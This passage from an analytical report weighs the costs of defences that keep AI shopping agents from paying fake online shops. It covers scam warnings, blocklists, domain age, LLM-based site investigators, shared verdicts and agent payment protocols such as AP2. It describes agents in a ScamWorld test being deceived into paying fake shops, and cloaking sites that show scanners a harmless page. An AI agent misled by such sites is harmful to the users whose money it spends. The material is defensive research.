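Across all tasks, the warning cut deception by 24 percentage points and lost 3% of legitimate tasks. If a deceived user loses $200, a task is worth $5 and the warning costs nothing, then the warning saves an average of $48 × *p* per site visited and loses $0.15 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of visited sites that are fake. It breaks even when *p* is 0.31%, or about one fake in every 320 sites visited.

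When fakes are rare, the break-even share is close to (*c* + *f* × *w*) / (*d* × *L*). Doubling the loss halves this share, and doubling the value of a task doubles it.

| Change from the starting assumptions | Break-even share of fakes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31% |
| Loss of $86.53 | 0.72% |
| Loss of $1,000 | 0.06% |
| Task worth $1 | 0.06% |
| Task worth $50 | 3.0% |
| Deception falls by only 11 points | 0.68% |
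| Only 1% of legitimate tasks lost | 0.10% |
| 7% of legitimate tasks lost | 0.72% |
| Check costs 3 cents | 0.37% |
| Check costs 20 cents | 0.73% |

The cost of a refusal depends heavily on the value of the task, which varies widely. A user who can place a refused order by hand in five minutes loses about $1 if their time is worth $12 an hour. If the agent refuses to buy a concert ticket that then sells out, the user may lose much more than $5.

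The 11-point reduction comes from a privacy reminder tested by Roy, Halder and colleagues, so the result does not depend entirely on ScamWorld's larger effect. Lost tasks are given as a range, 1% to 7%, because there were few legitimate runs. Results also vary by model. With Qwen, the warning raised detection from 81% to 99%, but the agent completed only 49 of 53 legitimate tasks. The break-even share for Qwen alone is about 1.1%.

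Treating the warning as free seems reasonable. Wu and colleagues don't report dollar costs, but their agents produced an average of 400 to 2,700 tokens per run, depending on the model. At $10 per million tokens, that is 0.4 to 2.7 cents per run. Even if the warning doubled the 2,700-token average, the break-even share would rise only to 0.37%. The input, which includes a screenshot at every step, would add to the cost.

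Nobody has measured how often agents reach fake sites, but wrongly leaving out the warning can cost far more than wrongly using it. If 0.1% of visited sites are fake, using the warning wastes about 10 cents per visit. If 5% are fake, leaving it out costs about $2.26 per visit. A company that doesn't know the true share should therefore use the warning.

Checking may also reduce the share of sites that are fake. If operators give up because agents rarely pay them, that share could fall below the break-even point for checking. If agents then stopped checking, fakes would become profitable again.

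### Blocklists miss most phishing sites

Checking an address against a blocklist adds almost nothing to the cost of a visit, because Chrome, Safari and Firefox already include Google Safe Browsing. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured how many phishing sites Safe Browsing covers. They collected 286,237 addresses that security companies, banks and internet providers had reported to an industry group over five months. They visited each one every 30 minutes until it went offline, and checked whether Google had listed it.

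Google's blocklist included only 18.4% of the addresses. The best of seven other blocklists, OpenPhish, included 5.8%. Addresses that redirected visitors to another page were about eight times less likely to be on Google's list. The fake ALDI shop's advert also used a redirect.

Google took 4.5 days on average to list an address, but the median was 5.8 hours, so a minority of very late listings raised the average. Even 5.8 hours is slow for phishing, since half of all the sites were offline within 5.5 hours. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which Lee and colleagues cite, found that the average campaign lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, but it covered only attacks related to PayPal.

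Lee and colleagues also report that 84% of sites went offline before Google listed them, but elsewhere they describe the 84% as sites that went offline sooner than Google's average delay. The second description fits their other results better, because the addresses on Google's list stayed online for a median of 7.9 hours, longer than the median delay. Google listed only about 3% of all the addresses while they were still live if the first description is right, and possibly more, but no more than 18.4%, if the second is.

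These were phishing sites, and fake shops may be different. A shop that stays online for months gives a blocklist more time to list it, but its customers may not complain until their deliveries are overdue.

A blocklist that catches only a small share of fake sites is still worth using, even when fakes are very rare, if it raises almost no false alarms and takes almost no resources to run. However, Lee and colleagues did not measure false alarms.

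### New domains deserve a closer look

An agent can also look up when someone registered a domain and, sometimes, who owns it. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found a median of 16.3 days between registration and blocklisting for domains that phishers registered themselves. A rule against domains less than 30 days old would therefore have caught more than half of them. It would have missed most hacked sites, for which the median was 86 days. The median also varied by brand, from 1.4 days for domains imitating the US Postal Service to 440 days for those imitating Microsoft.

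Refusing every new shop would be expensive. Suppose 4% of the new shops that agents visit are fake, as Bitaab and colleagues' data suggest, and agents would pay 31% of those, as they did in ScamWorld. If each payment loses $200, refusing all new shops saves an average of $2.48 per visit. But it also turns away 24 honest shops for every fake, which costs an average of $4.80 per visit if each lost task is worth $5. Refusing all new shops saves money only if more than about 7.5% of them are fake.

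The same figures justify spending up to about $2 on investigating a new shop. Domain age is therefore more useful for deciding which sites to investigate than which to refuse.

*DarkDNS* (2024) cites a Palo Alto Networks finding that 70% of newly registered domains were malicious, suspicious or "not safe for work". Those categories cover more than fake shops, so using 70% as the share of fake shops would overstate the benefit of refusal.

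Ownership records are less useful for small shops, because honest owners may hide their details too.

### Paying a model to investigate

A language model can also investigate a site before the agent buys anything. In *ScamFerret*, Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2025) gave a model a web address and nine tools for reading the site's text and links, searching the web, X and Reddit, and looking up the domain's registration, server and security-certificate records. The model chose a tool, read the result and decided what to do next, up to ten times, before giving a verdict with reasons.

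Using GPT-4, ScamFerret missed seven of 600 fake shops (1.2%) in English, German and Japanese, and wrongly flagged two of 600 genuine ones (0.3%). When GPT-4 instead judged each shop in a single step from its address and front page, it missed 15% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the genuine shops. Outside evidence greatly reduced both kinds of error, but the ScamWorld agents almost never looked for any.

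Investigating a site with GPT-4 cost $0.207 and took 73 seconds on average, compared with $0.058 and 12 seconds with GPT-3.5. These averages include other kinds of scam. The tests took place in April 2024, and Nakano and colleagues note that by August a newer OpenAI model cost a quarter as much per token. At that price, the GPT-4 investigation would have cost about 5 cents. Current models may do the same work for less.

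A $0.207 investigation can save more than it costs even when few sites are fake. If agents would otherwise pay 31% of fake shops, and ScamFerret catches those shops as reliably as other fake ones, it breaks even when 0.36% of shops are fake. The GPT-3.5 version missed 13% of fake shops and wrongly flagged 1.5% of genuine ones, but it costs so much less that it breaks even at 0.25%. The more accurate version is worth its extra cost only when more than about 1.2% of shops are fake.

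False alarms can outnumber correct warnings when fakes are rare. If 30 of 10,000 shops are fake, ScamFerret with GPT-4 would flag about 30 fakes and 30 honest shops. The single-step check would flag about 25 fakes and 650 honest shops.

ScamFerret probably makes more errors on newly built fakes than its measured error rates suggest. The scam sites used to test it came from public lists, so web searches may have found earlier warnings about them. Some of the genuine sites came from the review site Trustpilot, where evidence of real customers is easy to find. The model cited reviews in its reasons for 64% of verdicts. It also sometimes treated a lack of complaints as a sign that a site was genuine, although a newly opened fake shop would have no complaints either.

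A cheaper approach is to judge only the address. *MalURLBench* introduces URLGuard, a small language model trained on 280 examples, half of them harmless, and meant to filter links before an agent opens them. Training reduced the model's acceptance of disguised malicious addresses by an average of 81 percentage points. The reduction ranged from 99 points for customer service links to 30 for weather links, where URLGuard still accepted 70% of the malicious addresses.

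The researchers report no price, speed or false-alarm rate for URLGuard. Without a test on legitimate addresses, readers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from rejecting more links of every kind. An address filter would also do little against a fake shop with a plausible name of its own.

### Approved merchants and human confirmation

An agent that pays only merchants on an approved list avoids fakes that are not on it, as long as it can tell the listed merchants from their imitators. The main drawback is that it also turns away honest shops that are not on the list. If a user makes a fifth of their purchases at unlisted shops and each purchase is worth $5, refusing those purchases costs an average of $1 across all purchases. At ScamWorld's 31% rate for fake shops, the list then breaks even only if 1.6% of the shops are fake.

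Asking the user to confirm purchases from unlisted shops would be much cheaper than refusing them. A 30-second confirmation costs 10 cents if the user's time is worth $12 an hour. But a screen that shows only "ALDI", a television and a price gives the user little chance to spot the fraud. Showing that the domain is new and does not match the retailer's usual address would help. Users may also stop reading the confirmation requests if the agent asks too often.

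| Check | Price per site | Speed | Fakes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | Not reported | Median 5.8 hours to list a site | 82% of phishing addresses | Not measured |
| Domain less than 30 days old | Not reported | Not reported | Under half of phishers' own domains | Every honest new shop |
| GPT-4, single step | Not reported | Not reported | 15% of fake shops | 6.5% |
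| ScamFerret with GPT-3.5 | $0.058 | 12 seconds | 13% of fake shops | 1.5% |
| ScamFerret with GPT-4 | $0.207 | 73 seconds | 1.2% of fake shops | 0.3% |
| URLGuard | Not reported | Not reported | 0% to 70% of disguised addresses | Not measured |
| Approved-merchant list | Not reported | Not reported | Not measured | Every honest unlisted shop |
| Human confirmation | About $0.10, assumed | 30 seconds, assumed | Not measured | Not measured |

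The results in each row come from different test sites, so small differences between rows mean little. An agent could combine checks by looking up every site on a blocklist, investigating only new or unfamiliar shops, and asking the user about the doubtful ones. If one visit in 20 led to an investigation at GPT-4's 2024 price, the average cost would be about 1 cent per visit.

### Sharing one verdict

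When many agents visit the same site, they don't each need to investigate it. If 100 visits share one $0.207 investigation, the cost is 0.2 cents per visit. With ScamFerret's error rates for shops, the share of fakes at which checking breaks even falls from 0.36% to about 0.03%. Nearly all of the remaining cost comes from false alarms.

Sharing verdicts concentrates the harm from false alarms without reducing the average. An honest shop that looks slightly odd may lose a few orders if agents judge sites separately, but it may lose all its agent customers at once if they share a verdict. However, a successful appeal would restore all of them, so careful human review of disputed verdicts becomes affordable too.

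Sharing verdicts on fake sites is less useful when operators abandon domains quickly, because each verdict protects fewer visitors. Suppose agents visit a fake site at a steady rate for 48 hours. A verdict that arrives after 5.8 hours, Google's median delay, protects about 88% of the visits. If the operator abandons the address after five hours, the same verdict protects none. A company that investigates a site on an agent's first visit and shares the result within 73 seconds would protect nearly all the visits in both cases.

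Cloaking is harder to overcome because a scanner may check a different page from the one agents see. A company could instead check the page its own agents receive. This would catch a site that shows every agent the same page, but an operator could still show the first few agents a harmless one. Companies should therefore let "safe" verdicts expire quickly, especially for new domains, but can keep "fraudulent" verdicts longer.

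It also helps to attach the verdict to something the fraudster can't replace as easily as a domain, such as a merchant ID. Blocking the ten busiest merchant IDs in Bitaab and colleagues' study would have affected about 7,900 domains. The operators could apply for new merchant accounts, but that takes more effort than registering new domains.

### Cheap identities make newcomers suspect

In economics, a costly signal is an action that shows quality because it is worth taking for an honest party but not for a dishonest one. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) developed the idea, using the example of education, which can show ability if less able workers find it harder to get. A high price alone doesn't show that a shop is honest, because a fraudster might also find it worth paying.

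Costly signals, such as an entry fee for new shops, work better when defenders also detect fraud quickly. Suppose the fee is $1,000. An honest shop that earns $10 per sale recovers it after 100 sales. A fake shop that takes $86.53 per order and gets ten orders before its payment company closes the account takes only $865, which is less than the fee. If the fake lasts for 100 orders, it takes $8,653 and easily covers the fee.

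Most trust signals on a shop's own website fail this test because they cost a fraudster almost nothing. Domain age is only slightly better, since a fraudster can buy an expired domain or register a new one and wait. Waiting ties up very little money, but it slows down a fraudster whose domains keep getting blocked.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick model strangers who meet repeatedly and can each cooperate or cheat. When new identities are free, a cheat can escape a bad reputation by changing names. Other people can't distinguish an honest newcomer from a returning cheat, so they distrust each newcomer until that person has accepted worse treatment for a while.

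Friedman and Resnick showed that no other arrangement does much better while names remain free. They considered two remedies, charging for new names and giving each person one permanent name. Domain registration does neither, since anyone can buy another name for a few dollars. Stricter registration rules would move it closer to both.

Honest small shops can fail these checks. Their domains may be new, they have few reviews, and their owners may use a privacy service to keep a home address out of public records. ScamFerret's false alarms came partly from privacy services and phrases like "free shipping" that honest shops also use. A quarter of the phishing addresses in Lee and colleagues' data ended in .shop, so an agent might also distrust an honest business for using that ending.

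A new seller can avoid some of this distrust by starting on an established marketplace, but the marketplace takes a share of sales. At the 8% that He and colleagues assumed for many Amazon products, a seller pays $800 on $10,000 in sales.

A refundable deposit might be fairer than a fee. If a shop deposits $1,000 and gets it back after a year of honest trading, it loses only the interest, about $50 at 5%, while a fraudster would lose the whole deposit. Someone would have to hold the money and settle disputes, and even $1,000 may be too much for a very small business.

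A good record with a payment company also takes effort to fake, because it requires an identity check and real customers who don't complain. But one account can serve hundreds of fake shops, so each shop takes little effort unless the company monitors where its accounts are used.

### Who proves their identity to whom

Visa, Mastercard and Google have backed schemes for purchases by agents. Visa's and Mastercard's mainly help merchants verify agents, which lets a shop keep out malicious bots but does not protect an agent from a malicious shop.

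In Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent adds a cryptographic signature to its request, and the merchant checks the signature with the agent's public key. The guide describes no matching step in which the agent checks the merchant, although Visa said at launch that the protocol would help merchants and agents establish trust.

Mastercard's Agent Pay is adopting Web Bot Auth, which Digital Transactions, a payments news outlet, describes as a signature that proves bots and agents are authentic. The signature also identifies only the agent. Signed requests could even help fraudulent sites with cloaking, because a site that can check the signatures would know which visitors are real shopping agents. Companies could respond by sending signed scanners.

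Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, goes further. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a purchase without the user present works like this:

1. The user approves a set of limits on a trusted screen and signs them.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the final order.
3. The agent signs its approval of that exact order and payment.
4. The user's payment provider checks the payment against the user's limits and issues a payment token.
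5. The merchant checks the order against the limits and takes the payment.

The merchant's signature proves that whoever holds a certain key offered this order, and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the merchant is honest or will deliver. AP2 makes the merchant responsible for the integrity of its stock and prices, which offers little protection when the merchant is the fraudster.

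AP2 lets the user restrict purchases to approved merchants, but the merchant itself checks the limits on the order, and a fake shop could skip that step. The payment provider separately checks the limits on who may receive the money. A user who wants protection from fake shops therefore needs a limit on payees, and a provider that verifies the payee is really the merchant on the list.

The agent also prepares the limits that the user approves, so it may add a fake shop to the list if that shop has already deceived it. None of this helps if the agent types a card number into an ordinary checkout form outside AP2.

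*AGTP-MERCHANT* (2026), a draft internet standard, would fill this gap by having the agent verify the merchant's identity immediately before buying. A merchant that failed the check would trigger an "unverified" response. The standard's value would depend on how carefully the registry checked merchants before vouching for them. Payment companies' identity checks have already let many fraudulent shops through.

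### Spending limits, delays and refunds

Payment safeguards can make fraud less profitable even when the agent can't recognise a fake. AP2 allows limits on the amount of each payment, the total budget and the payment date. A payment limit of $50, but not $100, would have stopped the $86.53 television purchase. Limits also have to stay low for unfamiliar shops, where an agent with a $1,000 budget for one large purchase could lose all of it.

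Lower losses also make other checks less worthwhile. If a limit cuts the possible loss from $200 to $50, the break-even point for ScamWorld's warning rises from 0.31% to 1.2%.

Delaying payment until the goods arrive would stop shops that never deliver anything from profiting. A fraudster could respond by mailing something worthless with a valid tracking number, but this adds a cost to every order. AP2's limit on the payment date doesn't make payment depend on delivery. Waiting for delivery would also delay payment to honest shops, which is hardest on small ones that need the money to buy stock.

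Refunds reduce the fraudster's gain only if someone recovers the money from the fraudster. If a bank returns 80% of the user's $200 but the operator has already emptied the merchant account, the user loses $40, the bank loses $160, and the fraud is as profitable as before. Payment companies can prevent this by holding back part of a new merchant's income until the complaint period ends. This works like the refundable deposit, except that the merchant doesn't have to pay in advance.

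AP2 could make disputes easier to settle, because the signed records show what the user approved and what the merchant offered. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard for shopping by agents, has the agent's platform sign a record that already includes the merchant's signature, so neither party can easily deny the terms. But the records don't show whether a parcel arrived, and AP2 leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others. The records could also count against a user who approved broad limits and later says the purchase was unauthorised.

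Refunds also affect who has a reason to pay for checks. If the user can lose only $40, their break-even share for the warning rises to 1.5%. If the bank bears the other $160, its break-even share is much lower, because it loses little when an agent wrongly refuses an honest shop. A bank might therefore want stricter checks than its customers do. The company that runs the agent may have little reason to pay for checks unless it bears some of the losses.
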